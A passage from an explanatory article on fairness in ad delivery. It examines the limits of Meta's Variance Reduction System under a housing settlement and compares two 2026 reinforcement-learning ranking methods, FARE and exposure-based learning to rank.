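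Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements but has published no targets for them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55–60% when they labelled it as employment or credit, not much below the 60–65% without VRS. The evidence comes from only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets mattered more than the technology.

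### From impressions to homes

Some gaps in the settlement come from what it counts. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal impressions for men and women. Coverage is also measured by the number of advertisements rather than impressions. The 19% of advertisements allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race could account for 79% of all impressions if they were the largest ones. This estimate is based on about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms. Nobody has shown that Meta exempts large advertisers, and Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that pass and fail.

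The limit is also weak for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the eligible impressions and receives none, the variance is only 10%, and the advertisement passes. Because the baseline is the targeted audience, an advertisement aimed at an area where white users make up 90% of eligible impressions has zero variance if they also receive 90% of its actual impressions.

A larger gap is that the compliance data cover impressions and variances, but not who enquired, viewed the flat or signed a lease. If a landlord ignores half the enquiries from Black applicants, equal exposure does not correct that discrimination, and neither the controller's state nor its reward would reflect it. Exposure still matters, because people can't answer an advertisement they never see. But the lending models were designed to track how a decision affected the borrower, whereas VRS learns only to correct its own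 delivery. Extending it to housing outcomes would require advertisers to report whom they accepted. Someone would also have to link those reports to race, which Meta's privacy measures are meant to prevent.

### Learned rankings in 2026

Two research systems from 2026 include more in the objective than Meta does. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026) divides first place among categories of content in a financial app, where contracts may promise each category a share. The state includes each category's predicted click rate, the uncertainty of that prediction, its share so far, its shortfall and the time left. The action raises or lowers each category's score. The reward penalizes departures from the target shares and, unlike Meta's reward, also penalizes the loss of predicted clicks caused by the correction.

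Chinta and colleagues compared two learned policies with a simple rule that sets the correction according to a category's shortfall, the uncertainty of its predicted clicks and the time left. One learned policy did better on artificial data and the other on records from a video app, but the simple rule was better than both at meeting the target shares. The tests involved no live users and at most ten categories, all of which appeared in every list.

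*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the ranking model itself. A small change in scores usually leaves a sorted list unchanged but occasionally swaps two items, which gives a training algorithm little information about how to adjust the scores. The method therefore builds each list by drawing items at random, one at a time, with higher-scored items more likely to be drawn, and estimates each item's exposure from many such lists. A designer can then train the model on any smooth function of exposure, including one with a fairness penalty.

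To learn efficiently, the method credits each placement separately, because otherwise the items below an excellent first item would be credited for its quality. It also calculates the odds for first place exactly instead of sampling them. It trained faster than earlier methods of this kind and produced better rankings. But it does not track past exposure, so it makes rankings fair in expectation without making up for earlier shortfalls.

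Meta needed a learned controller because its system has to act without a label for the viewer's group, and most of what the controller learns is a substitute for that label. FARE always has the category of what it is placing, so it can correct a shortfall directly with a formula.
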